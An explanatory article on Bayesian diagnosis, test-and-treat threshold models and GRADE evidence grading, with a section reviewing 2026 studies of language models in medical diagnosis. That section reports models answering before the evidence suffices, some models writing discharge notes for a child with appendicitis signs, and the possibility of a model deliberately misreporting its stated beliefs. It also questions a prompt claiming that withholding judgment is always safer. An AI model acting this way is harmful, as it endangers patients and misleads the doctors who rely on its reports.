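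Something like this may explain why Holleman and Simel (1997), in *Quantitative assessments from the clinical examination*, found that ranking suffered too. They used bedside findings to detect airflow limitation in patients awaiting assessment before surgery, with a breathing test as the reference standard. Multiplying the ratios for seven findings gave an ROC area of 0.69, the single best finding gave 0.75, and three findings chosen by logistic regression gave 0.79. The difference between 0.75 and 0.79 could easily be chance, so the single best finding did about as well as the regression, and apparently better than all seven findings combined.

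### Remedies and the data they need

The most direct remedy is to measure the likelihood ratio of a whole combination of findings, so that no ratios need to be multiplied. The American Academy of Family Physicians describes a study of 309 patients in which the presence of all the findings on a short list had a likelihood ratio of 220 for obstructive airway disease. That estimate is fragile because a ratio of 220 means that fewer than one in 220 people without the disease had all the findings. If the ratio came straight from the counts, that is at most one person in a study of this size.

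Each added yes-or-no finding also doubles the number of possible combinations. Ten findings have 1,024, so a complete table needs 1,023 separate probabilities for people with the disease and as many for people without it. Assuming the findings are independent within each group reduces each set to ten. Charniak (1983), in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, reported that most researchers in medical artificial intelligence had rejected Bayesian methods because they seemed to require either an impossible number of statistics or "absurd" assumptions.

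Norusis and Jacquez (1975) proposed a compromise in *Diagnosis. II. Diagnostic models based on attribute clusters*. Their method sorts the findings into clusters, estimates the probability of each combination of findings within a cluster, and multiplies these probabilities only across clusters. If ten findings fell into five pairs, the method would need 15 probabilities for each group of patients.

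A decision rule such as the revised Geneva score accounts for overlap between findings because its developers set the points by looking at all the findings together. A doctor who also multiplies in a separate ratio for a finding already in the score counts that finding twice. Such rules were scarce for a long time. *Clinical prediction rules. A review and suggested modifications of methodological standards* (1997) found only 30 in four general medical journals over four years.

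Many rules come from logistic regression, which fits an equation of this form:

log(odds of disease) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if a finding is present and 0 if it is absent, and each b is the weight of that finding when the others stay the same. If two findings duplicate each other, the regression gives the pair the weight of one. Researchers must estimate these weights from patients in whom every finding was recorded, and cannot reconstruct them from separate studies of each finding. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that this is difficult for tests done in sequence, because doctors often order the second test only after certain results on the first. If most patients with a negative D-dimer never have a scan, the data contain little information about how often both tests are wrong in the same patient.

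A Bayesian network represents the reasons for the overlap in a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For each item, the network needs only its probabilities given the items that point to it. The clot-size calculation above was a small network, with arrows from the clot to its size and from its size to both test results. It needed eight numbers instead of the five that independence requires. But whoever builds a network has to know which arrows to draw, and a shared cause that nobody has thought of will still produce double-counting.

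Without such data, a doctor or program can shrink the combined ratio by raising it to a power w between 0 and 1. With two duplicate findings that each have a ratio of 4, a power of 0.5 reduces the combined ratio from 16 to 4, which gives the correct probability of 50%. With two independent findings, the same power also gives 50%, but the correct probability is 80%. Choosing w well therefore requires data on the overlap, which the doctor or program lacks. When Holleman and Simel adjusted the ratios of their three chosen findings, accuracy, measured by ROC area, did not improve. ROC area measures only ranking, so calibration may have improved.

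The simplest remedy is to use only the strongest finding from each group that probably shares a cause. The strongest finding is the one whose likelihood ratio changes the odds most, so a ratio of 0.1 is as strong as a ratio of 10. In assessing the example patient for pneumonia, the doctor might count the crackles and leave out the cough. She needs only published ratios and some knowledge of how the disease works. This method wastes evidence when the findings are less closely related than she thinks, but a somewhat overcautious estimate will often do less harm than a confident one that counts the same evidence twice.

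### More than two diseases

A likelihood ratio compares people who have a disease with people who don't, and the second group may include people with several other diseases. Findings that are independent within each disease can then be dependent within that group as a whole.

This example uses the earlier shortlist of pneumonia, pleurisy and a clot. The patient has no shadow on the X-ray and no high fever, and the two findings are independent among patients with the same disease. The X-ray figures are the same as before, and the fever figures are invented.

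| | Pneumonia | Pleurisy | Clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| No shadow on the X-ray | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| No high fever | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Product of the three | 0.010 | 0.216 | 0.144 |
| Final probability | 3% | 58% | 39% |

The last row divides each product by their sum, 0.370. If the doctor instead compares a clot with "no clot", the absence of a shadow has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 and the absence of fever a ratio of 0.8 / 0.425 = 1.88. Multiplying the prior odds of a clot by both ratios gives a 51% probability of a clot. This is too high, because both findings are equally common in pleurisy and in a clot, so the odds of pleurisy to a clot must stay at three to two and the probability of a clot cannot exceed 40%. Multiplying the ratios counts the evidence against pneumonia twice, because the ratio for fever was calculated as if the missing shadow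 had not already made pneumonia unlikely.

This problem is general. With three diseases, a finding that distinguishes any of them must separate at least two of the three pairs. Two such findings must therefore both separate at least one of the same pairs, and they will be dependent in any group that mixes those two diseases. *Independence assumptions and Bayesian updating* (1985) discusses a theorem about this conflict between assumptions. The solution is to keep a separate probability for each disease, as the table does, which requires knowing how common each finding is in each disease.

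### Two diseases at once

The table also assumes that the patient has exactly one disease. Someone with pneumonia can have a clot as well, but if a program's disease probabilities must add up to 100%, a high probability of pneumonia leaves little for the clot. Calculating each disease separately has the opposite fault, because the same breathlessness counts in full toward every disease.

A noisy-OR model lies between the two. It assumes that each disease independently has some chance of causing a finding, and that the finding is absent only if every disease present fails to cause it:

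P(finding absent) = (1 − q₀) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

Here q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each disease, if present, causes the finding, and q₀ is the chance that something else does. Suppose a clot causes breathlessness 80% of the time, pneumonia 70% and other things 10%, and that the patient has independent chances of 20% for a clot and 50% for pneumonia. Breathlessness raises the probability of a clot to 35%. If an X-ray then proves pneumonia, the probability of a clot falls to 24%, because the pneumonia accounts for most of the breathlessness.

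*Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 1993) compared the three approaches on 20 clinicopathological conferences, the kind of case that Eddy and Clanton had studied. All three used the same knowledge base of 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, so only the assumptions differed. The patient in the first case had four diseases. The noisy-OR model assigned a probability above 50% to five diseases, the disease-by-disease model to 43, and the single-disease model to none.

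The noisy-OR model agreed best with the diagnoses established at autopsy, although the single-disease model did better in some cases where the patient had only one disease. The noisy-OR model still ranked the correct diagnosis 74th or lower in three of the 20 cases, and it took up to three hours per case on a computer of the time, while the other two models took less than a second. In *Probabilistic Evaluation of Candidates and Symptom Clusterings for Multidisorder Diagnosis*, Wu dealt with the number of possible combinations by calculating a single probability for a whole group of them, so that a program can discard an unlikely group without examining each member.

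### When the patient isn't sure

Every calculation so far has treated a finding as definitely present or absent, but patients often give less definite answers. The illustrative patient might reply, "I think so, a bit," when asked whether one leg was swollen last week.

The doctor can treat the answer itself as the finding. Suppose that one-sided swelling occurs in 40% of people with a clot and 10% of people without one, a ratio of 4. Suppose also that 60% of people whose leg was swollen would answer "I think so", as would 20% of people whose leg was not. (All these figures are invented.) The probability of hearing the answer is then

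with a clot: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36

without a clot: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24

The answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability of a clot from 20% to 27%. Recording a plain "yes" would have raised it to 50%, and recording "no" would have lowered it to 14%. A program that accepts only "yes" or "no" will make one of these mistakes.

Another method, proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, averages the two definite results, weighting each by the current probability of swelling or no swelling. In this example, 36% of the patients who say "I think so" had a swollen leg, and 0.36 × 50% + 0.64 × 14% again gives 27%. The method goes wrong if the doctor takes the patient's tone as the probability. "I think so" may sound like 70%, which would put the probability of a clot at 39%, but swelling is uncommon to begin with, and most patients who give this answer did not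 have it.

Both methods assume that a clot affects the patient's answer only by making the leg swell. A patient who has read about clots and fears one may remember swelling more readily, whatever the leg looked like. Asking again later in the conversation will not fix this, since the second answer comes from the same memory and worry.

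## Deciding whether to test, treat or stop

The illustrative patient's probability of a clot is 3% after a negative D-dimer and 28% after a positive one. A CT scan after the positive D-dimer raises the probability to 89% if the scan is positive and lowers it to 6.6% if it is negative. To decide what to do, the doctor also needs to know how probable a clot must be before scanning or treating is worth the harm. Anticoagulants, the drugs that stop clots from growing, can cause serious bleeding, and the scan involves radiation and an injected dye that can damage the kidneys.

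### The threshold model

In 1975, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out how a doctor with no more tests to order should decide whether to treat. They extended the model to cover testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). It uses three quantities on a common scale. B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, compared with leaving that person untreated. H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have it, and T is the harm of the test itself.

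If the probability of disease is p, treating the patient gives an average gain over doing nothing of

gain from treating = p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is zero when p equals H / (H + B), the treatment threshold. Above it, treatment does more good than harm on average.

A doctor who tests first will treat only if the result is positive. Let TP be the test's sensitivity and TN its specificity, with FN = 1 − TP and FP = 1 − TN. Then

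gain from testing = p × TP × B − (1 − p) × FP × H − T

Testing becomes better than doing nothing where this gain rises above zero, and treating at once becomes better than testing where the two gains are equal. Solving for p in each case gives two more thresholds:

test threshold = (FP × H + T) / (FP × H + TP × B)

test-treatment threshold = (TN × H − T) / (TN × H + FN × B)

A doctor should test only when the probability of disease is between the test threshold and the test-treatment threshold. Below the test threshold, she should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, she should treat without testing, because too many of the negative results would be wrong.

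For the illustrative patient, suppose that B = 5, H = 1 and T = 0.1. Leaving a clot untreated is then five times as bad as treating someone who has none, and ten scans do as much harm as one unnecessary course of treatment. The CT scan has a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 96%, so

treatment threshold = 1 / 6 = 16.7%

test threshold = (0.04 + 0.1) / (0.04 + 4.15) = 3.3%

test-treatment threshold = (0.96 − 0.1) / (0.96 + 0.85) = 47.5%

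If the probability of a clot is 3.0%, after a negative D-dimer, the doctor should stop. At 28%, after a positive one, she should order the scan, and at 89% she should treat. In a hospital without a scanner, she should also treat at 28%, since that is above the treatment threshold of 16.7%. The scan raises the average gain from 0.70 to 1.05, mainly because people without a clot avoid the drugs.

The decision to stop at 3.0% is close. Scanning this patient anyway would lose about 0.01 on the same scale, and a doctor who considered a missed clot slightly worse would scan. Real patients seem to be safer than the illustrative figures suggest. *Integrated management of acute pulmonary embolism and the post-pulmonary embolism syndrome* reports on two current strategies for ruling out embolism without a scan, in which 0.3% and 0.61% of the patients ruled out this way were found to have a clot within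 three months.

Some patients have too low a risk of embolism to be given even a D-dimer. *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (2004) used Pauker and Kassirer's method to put the test threshold for suspected embolism at 1.8%. The blood test is harmless in itself, but as *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* explains, a positive result obliges the doctor to order a CT scan, which does more harm than good in such low-risk patients. The illustrative figures give a similar threshold, since a D-dimer followed by a scan if positive has a positive average gain only when the probability of a clot is above 2.1%.

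The formulas treat every test as having two results, and Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this makes the model recommend too little testing. Many tests return a number, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease already is. With separate likelihood ratios for ranges of the D-dimer, as in the earlier example, a very high result puts the probability of disease at 65%, so the doctor could treat the patient without a scan.

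### When the scan is negative but doubt remains

After a positive D-dimer and a negative scan, the patient's probability of a clot is 6.6%. This is well below the treatment threshold, so the doctor should not treat if she has no more tests to run. But it is above the 3.3% test threshold, which seems to justify another scan.

It doesn't, because the formula assumes that the scan would still find 83% of clots, and repeating a test tends to produce the same errors. The doctor needs a test that fails for different reasons, such as an ultrasound of the leg veins, where most lung clots begin. Suppose that ultrasound finds a leg clot in 40% of people with an embolism and wrongly reports one in 3% of other people, and that its harm is 0.02 (all invented figures). Its test threshold is then 2.5%, so it is worth doing. A positive result would raise the probability of an embolism to 48%, and the doctor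 would treat. A negative result would lower it to 4.2%, which is below the treatment threshold. If no other useful test remained, she would then stop and tell the patient to come back if the breathlessness got worse.

The 6.6% may be too pessimistic, as the PERC paper cites 3% as the reported upper limit for false negatives after a CT scan. But *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with High Pretest Probability* found that a negative scan was not enough to rule out embolism in high-probability patients, even when combined with a negative D-dimer. It used data from 12 American emergency departments and took 1.8% as the level at which doctors can stop.

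### Where the benefits and harms come from

The 78-year-old woman who became breathless after abdominal surgery had a 70% probability of a clot. Under the model, with B = 5 and H = 1, she should be treated without a scan, because a negative scan would still leave a 29% chance of a clot. But her surgical wound is fresh, so anticoagulants are more likely to make her bleed. If this triples H, the thresholds change enough that she should no longer be treated without a scan.

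| | H = 0.5 | H = 1 | H = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test threshold | 2.9% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| Treatment threshold | 9.1% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| Test-treatment threshold | 28.6% | 47.5% | 74.5% |

At H = 3, the doctor should scan her first, and should not treat her if the scan is negative. The left-hand column could describe a patient who worries much less about bleeding than most. That patient should have a scan even after a negative D-dimer, because 3.0% is above the test threshold in that column.

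Researchers can estimate B and H from published rates of death and illness, or they can ask doctors at what probability they would treat and calculate the ratio of B to H from the answer. The two methods gave very different results for tuberculosis in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023). Health workers in Rwanda put their treatment threshold at 52.5%, while a calculation from the literature gave 2.7%. The health workers' threshold implies that treating a healthy person is slightly worse than leaving someone with tuberculosis untreated, whereas the calculated one implies that leaving the disease untreated is 36 times as bad as treating a healthy person.

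One explanation is that clinicians mind a death caused by their treatment more than a death they failed to prevent. Including regret and cost in the calculation raised the Rwandan threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, closer to the intuitive figure. But in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, where the intuitive threshold was 25%, the same change lowered the calculated threshold from 2.9% to 2.0%. Doctors may also be thinking of limited drugs and crowded clinics, which the calculation leaves out. The patient's condition matters too. Doctors in South Africa, judging hypothetical hospital patients with HIV, had a treatment threshold of 3.4% if the patient was unstable and 79.6% if the patient was stable.

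None of this says how the patient feels about the risks. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, add a weight for how bad the patient considers the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the disease. They apply it to people who have already had a clot and must decide whether to keep taking an anticoagulant. In a trial of the drug rivaroxaban, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, against 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%. Bleeding rose by 4.8 percentage points. The drug is worth taking if the risk of another clot without it exceeds

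weight × 0.048 / 0.812

A patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot has a weight of 1 and a threshold of 5.9%. Most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which gives a threshold of 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and their threshold is 0.3%. Two patients with a 5% risk could therefore reasonably make opposite choices, and a program that used a single threshold would be wrong for one of them.

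Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against using the formula for an uncertain diagnosis here. These patients have definitely had a clot, and the formula would count the new clot that the drug should prevent as both the disease and its consequence. This gives an implausible threshold of 83%.

### Premature closure in language models

Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before the evidence is sufficient. In the threshold model, the doctor stops testing while the probability of disease is still between the test and test-treatment thresholds. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1 for a broader version of this fault. They counted any case in which a model committed to an answer when it should have asked for more information, abstained, refused or sent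 the patient for urgent care.

They first took 990 multiple-choice medical questions and removed the correct option from half of them. The models could abstain, but on these altered questions they chose a wrong option between 53% and 82% of the time. A stricter prompt, which told them to abstain unless highly confident, cut the average from about 70% to 48%. With that prompt, four of the models lost only about one point of accuracy on the intact questions, while Grok 3 lost more.

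Handler and colleagues then used 861 realistic health conversations, in which the models answered inappropriately 30% of the time on average. The failures were concentrated in questions that physicians had judged to lack necessary context but contain no sign of danger. The models answered 73% to 96% of these without asking for more. When the missing context came with signs of an emergency, the rate was 5% to 36%. The models were evidently much better at detecting danger than at detecting that they lacked information. They did worst on 191 questions that physicians had written to trap them. One was a request for notes discharging a five-year-old with antibiotics, although the child had the classic signs of appendicitis. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes.

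These rates don't measure premature closure alone. An exam question usually contains the whole case, so a model that picks a wrong option has failed to reject the options on offer, which is not the same as stopping too early. In the conversations, Handler and colleagues illustrate premature closure with Grok 3's reply to a patient with hand tremors, but that reply listed possible causes and recommended follow-up, so it hardly settled on one cause. The standard prompt had also asked for a "clear, direct" answer. The main results rely on GPT-5.4 as the judge, although it was one of the models under test.

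The stricter prompt for the exam questions included the statement "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess". That is reasonable in an exam with a missing answer, but not as a rule for patients. If the probability of a clot is 30% and no further test is available, withholding treatment is more dangerous than treating.

### MedEVM: deciding when the evidence is enough

A test of when a model stops gathering evidence should reveal the evidence gradually and let the model choose when to answer. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called MedEVM. It contains 1,050 cases from published case reports, each split into an average of 25.6 short items of evidence. The model sees ten candidate diagnoses at the start and then one item at a time. After each item it must either wait or give a final answer.

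Every case has a sufficiency point, the first item at which the evidence rules out all but one candidate diagnosis. In one case, a 56-year-old man has been losing his hearing in one ear for a year. The first eight items, including a clay-like substance found behind the eardrum during an operation, leave more than one diagnosis possible. The ninth item, branching fungal threads seen under the microscope, identifies a fungus ball in the middle ear. An answer before the ninth item counts as early even if it is correct.

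Feng and colleagues tested nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families. They also ran seven of these in reasoning mode, in which a model works through the problem at length before responding.

| Model | Early answers | Early, with reasoning | Correct when it answered | Correct, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 99.7% | 30.5% | 12.0% |
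| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 99.6% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

The two Kimi models, which Feng and colleagues ran only without reasoning, answered early in 15.8% and 17.0% of cases. They and DeepSeek also made the opposite mistake, giving no answer in 31% to 37% of cases even after seeing all the information. Ignorance of the diseases doesn't explain the early answers, because when a model reached the sufficiency point, it gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%, depending on the model.

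Surprisingly, reasoning made things much worse. Feng and colleagues show that it also made the models' confidence less accurate, but they do not show why. The effect is too large to come from small errors in the sufficiency points, because even when they allowed answers up to two items early, the reasoning models still answered too early in 85.5% to 98.4% of cases.

MedEVM defines "early" strictly, though. The sufficiency point comes on average at item 21.3, about five sixths of the way through a case, and it requires certainty among the candidates, which is almost never necessary in Pauker and Kassirer's model. A doctor who treats the illustrative patient at 89% is acting sensibly, but MedEVM would count the diagnosis as premature if another candidate remained possible. Waiting also has no penalty in MedEVM, while in a hospital the next item may require a biopsy or a day's delay. The stronger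 evidence of a fault is that the early answers were usually wrong, with even the best model getting only 47.1% of them right.

Feng and colleagues also shuffled the items before the sufficiency point without changing their content. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence does not affect the final probability. Yet the outcome changed in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, depending on the model. A change meant a different diagnosis or an answer in only one of the two orders. Much of this probably comes from stopping early, since a model that stops at item ten will have read different items in each order. Among comparisons where both runs reached the sufficiency point, the eight models with enough data changed their outcome 6.2% to 20.6% of the time, although their probabilities for the candidates were almost the same. Some of that is general instability, since just reassigning the letters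 A to J among the candidates changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes.

### Blocking early answers

To measure how much accuracy models lose by answering early, Feng and colleagues reran every case that a model had answered before the sufficiency point, this time blocking its answers until that point. After that, the model could answer at any time. Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen3-32B, for example, went from 32.6% to 62.3% on its 371 early cases. Only 1.9% to 6.2% of the cases changed from correct to incorrect.

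Across all 1,050 cases, the gain ranged from 5.3 points for the Kimi models, which seldom answered early, to 44.9 points for Qwen3-8B, which nearly always did. Some gain was expected because the models had more evidence when they answered. A hospital could not use this method, because nobody can mark the sufficiency point in advance for a patient whose diagnosis is unknown.

Feng and colleagues therefore built EVD-Harness, a program that runs around an unmodified language model and tries to judge whether the evidence so far is sufficient. It relies on a reference collection compiled from other case reports, whose pages give the findings that distinguish diseases doctors confuse. After each new item of evidence, the harness works as follows.

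1. It adds the item to a complete record of the patient and retrieves the relevant reference pages.
2. The model proposes a diagnosis or waits. It sees all the evidence but only its own last two actions, so that a long run of waiting doesn't encourage more waiting.
3. If the model proposes a diagnosis, a separate call to the same model reviews it. The reviewer must explain which findings favour the diagnosis over its competitors, name anything still missing, and quote the patient's record.
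4. Ordinary code checks that each quotation appears word for word in the record, and allows one attempt at correction.
5. The harness submits the diagnosis only if the reviewer accepts it, finds no remaining gap and has valid quotations. Otherwise it waits for the next item.

| Model | Accuracy, alone → harness | Early answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 50.2% → 14.9% | 2.7% → 2.4% |
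| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% → 68.4% | 22.3% → 17.8% | 39.3% → 1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% → 62.9% | 36.0% → 14.4% | 16.4% → 6.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 20.4% | 5.3% → 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% → 85.3% | 11.3% → 10.9% | 59.8% → 8.4% |

Accuracy here counts a missing answer as an error. The harness also made the models far less sensitive to the order of the evidence. Shuffling it changed 28.5% to 44.5% of outcomes for the models alone and 0.9% to 4.5% with the harness.

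The size of these gains is less certain than it appears in the table. Kimi-K2.6 on its own answered early in 49.6% of cases here but in 17.0% in the earlier experiment, and Feng and colleagues don't explain the difference. Claude Opus 4.8 improved most, but mostly because of the harness's response format and short action history, which are unrelated to weighing evidence. On a subset of 200 cases, these alone raised its accuracy from 37.5% to 75.0%, and adding the reference pages and reviewer raised it another 11.5 points. For the other four models, the format and short history alone slightly lowered accuracy, so their gains came from the reference pages and reviewer.

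Feng and colleagues removed each component in turn on the same 200 cases. Removing the reference pages lowered accuracy by 9.0 to 14.5 points, more than removing the reviewer, which lowered it by 3.5 to 9.0. On a separate set of questions that supplied the whole case at once, all five models did better without the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 77.6% without it and 69.8% with it. The reviewer can only accept a diagnosis or ask for more evidence, which is a handicap when no more evidence is available.

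MedEVM is built from case reports, which favour unusual patients, so it can't show how well the harness would work in an ordinary clinic. The reference pages also come from case reports, which may give them an advantage on this test. The model never has to think of the diagnosis, which is always among the ten candidates, or choose what to ask. Feng and colleagues had three language models mark the sufficiency points and kept only the cases where all three agreed. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.8, which they later tested with the harness. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds checked 200 of the cases and judged 94.0% of them accurately annotated.

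The harness also does not include B or H. It requires the same degree of support whether the disease is harmless or could kill the patient overnight, whereas a doctor would act on much weaker evidence in an emergency.

### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

A program could supply the missing thresholds by asking a model for the probability of a clot and comparing the answer with 3.3%, 16.7% and 47.5%. This works well only if the stated probability reflects the information the model has gathered about the patient. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check whether it does.

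Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 20% probability of a clot, and 20 of them have one. When asked separately for a decision, it diagnoses a clot in 30 of the 100. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model uses, about six of those 30 should have clots. If 12 do, the model's decisions reflect something about the patients that its stated probability leaves out. This check doesn't require knowing the model's B and H, because they can affect how readily it diagnoses a clot but can't help it tell which patients have one when their probabilities are equal.

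Yamin and colleagues ran it on four diagnostic tasks, covering structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They used GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model gave a probability in one conversation and, in another, chose to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information that the probabilities did not.

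Knowing the decision as well as the probability usually reduced the error in predicting who had the disease by only a small amount, averaging about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, but 15% for Llama. Adjusting the probabilities to match the observed rates of disease did not remove the discrepancy.

A model should also diagnose more often as its stated probability rises. This clearly happened in nine of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on the fever task clearly broke the pattern. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing both checks wouldn't prove that a model acts on its stated probability, since a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could pass too.

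For the stronger models, comparing a stated probability with explicit thresholds would therefore lose a little of what the model has learned, but a doctor could see the thresholds and change them for a patient who fears bleeding more than most patients do. The bigger risk is that the stated probability is wrong, as GPT-4's was after the positive stress test.

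## Grading a body of research evidence

Every probability that the illustrative patient's doctor compares with a threshold depends on likelihood ratios from research. QUADAS and similar checklists help reviewers judge each study behind a ratio. Reviewers also need a way to rate how far a doctor can trust all the studies on a question together, and most methods start from a ranking of study designs.

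### Why researchers rank study designs

In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed encainide or flecainide to heart attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats. These patients were more likely than other survivors to die suddenly, and both drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed that the drugs would prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. Its investigators enrolled patients in whom a drug had already suppressed extra heartbeats, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. In 1989 they stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many of the patients taking them were dying. The full results, published in 1991, covered an average of ten months. Of the 755 patients on the two drugs, 63 died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or one extra death for every 21 people treated. Doctors then largely stopped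 prescribing the drugs to such patients.

A study without random assignment could easily have made the drugs look good. The CAST investigators later found that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress survived better than the rest, whichever treatment they then received. Anyone who compared patients who responded to a drug with those who didn't would have seen fewer deaths among the responders and credited the drug. Random assignment prevents this mistake because chance spreads such differences evenly between the groups, including differences nobody has thought of.

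An evidence hierarchy ranks study designs by how well they guard against errors of this kind. In 1979 a Canadian task force on health check-ups put evidence from at least one randomised trial at the top of its ranking and the opinions of respected authorities at the bottom. Researchers have since proposed more than 80 hierarchies.

### Each kind of question has its own ranking

Treatments and tests are best studied with different designs, so the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford ranks study designs separately for each kind of question. Its 2011 rankings for treatments and tests are roughly as follows.

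| Level | Does this treatment help? | Is this test accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic review of randomised trials | Systematic review of level 2 studies |
| 2 | Randomised trial, or an observational study with a dramatic effect | Cross-sectional study in which everyone has the same reference standard and assessors are blinded |
| 3 | Controlled study without randomisation | Study with non-consecutive patients or an inconsistent reference standard |
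| 4 | Case series or case-control study | Case-control study, or one with a poor reference standard |
| 5 | Reasoning from mechanism | Reasoning from mechanism |

The argument for encainide was level 5 reasoning about a treatment.

Randomisation adds little to a study of a test's accuracy, because researchers compare each patient's test result with that same patient's true condition. The study's reliability depends on which patients they enrol and how they establish that condition. Schünemann, Mustafa and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines*, prefer studies that enrol consecutive or randomly chosen patients whose diagnosis is in doubt.

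Randomised trials are again the best design for finding out whether testing benefits patients. Researchers can randomly assign people to different testing strategies and compare deaths, symptoms and costs. Such trials are scarce, so guideline panels usually have to infer a test's benefit from its accuracy.

### How GRADE works

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most widely used system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, use or endorse it. Reviewers give one rating to all the studies of an outcome, such as deaths within 30 days. Each rating has a standard meaning and standard wording for the result.

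| Certainty | What it means | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate | "reduces" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but may be substantially different | "probably reduces" |
| Low | The true effect may well be substantially different | "may reduce" |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different | "very uncertain" |

The starting rating depends on the study design. Randomised trials of a treatment start at high, and other treatment studies start at low. Well-designed accuracy studies start at high. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating, each of which can lower it by one level or sometimes more.

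1. **Risk of bias.** The studies have faults that could push the result in one direction. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, advise reviewers to rate down in most cases where studies at high risk of bias carry more than roughly 55% to 65% of the weight. If sound studies carry enough weight and give a different answer, reviewers should rely on those alone. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, six weak trials suggested that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days, while three sound ones suggested 1.0 day. The reviewers used the three sound trials and did not lower the rating.
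2. **Inconsistency.** The studies disagree and nobody can explain why. The second part of the test-accuracy guidance, also called *GRADE guidelines* (Schünemann, Mustafa and colleagues, 2020), describes blood tests for tuberculosis outside the lungs whose sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100%.
3. **Indirectness.** The patients, treatments, comparisons or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question. Before CAST, the evidence on encainide and flecainide concerned extra heartbeats, when doctors needed to know about deaths.
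4. **Imprecision.** The confidence interval includes values that would lead to different conclusions. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, return to steroids for pneumonia, which prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. If the smallest reduction that patients would consider important is 10 per 1,000, the interval crosses it and reviewers should rate down. If it is 5, they shouldn't.
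5. **Publication bias.** Researchers or sponsors have probably left unfavourable results unpublished. *Core GRADE 4* cites 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, which judged 38 of them positive. Of those, 37 reached print. Of the other 36, 22 never did, and 11 appeared as if they were positive. A doctor reading the journals would have found 48 favourable trials out of 51.

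A very large effect can raise a rating that started at low. Babies who sleep on their fronts have about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, and hidden differences between families are unlikely to explain a ratio that large. *Core GRADE 4* suggests going up one level for a relative risk above 2 and two levels for one above 5. A dose-response gradient, in which larger doses go with larger effects, can also raise the rating, but it can mislead. Researchers found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause.

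The third reason applies when the likely biases would have hidden the effect, for example when the sicker patients received a treatment and still did better. Core GRADE, a simplified version from 2025, doesn't list this as a reason to rate up. Its users instead consider the direction of bias when deciding whether to rate down.

The rules for rating up evidence about tests are unsettled. A heart attack becomes steadily more likely as the level of troponin in the blood rises. This looks like a dose-response gradient, but Schünemann and colleagues could not agree whether it should count as one.

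### The 2025 Core GRADE papers

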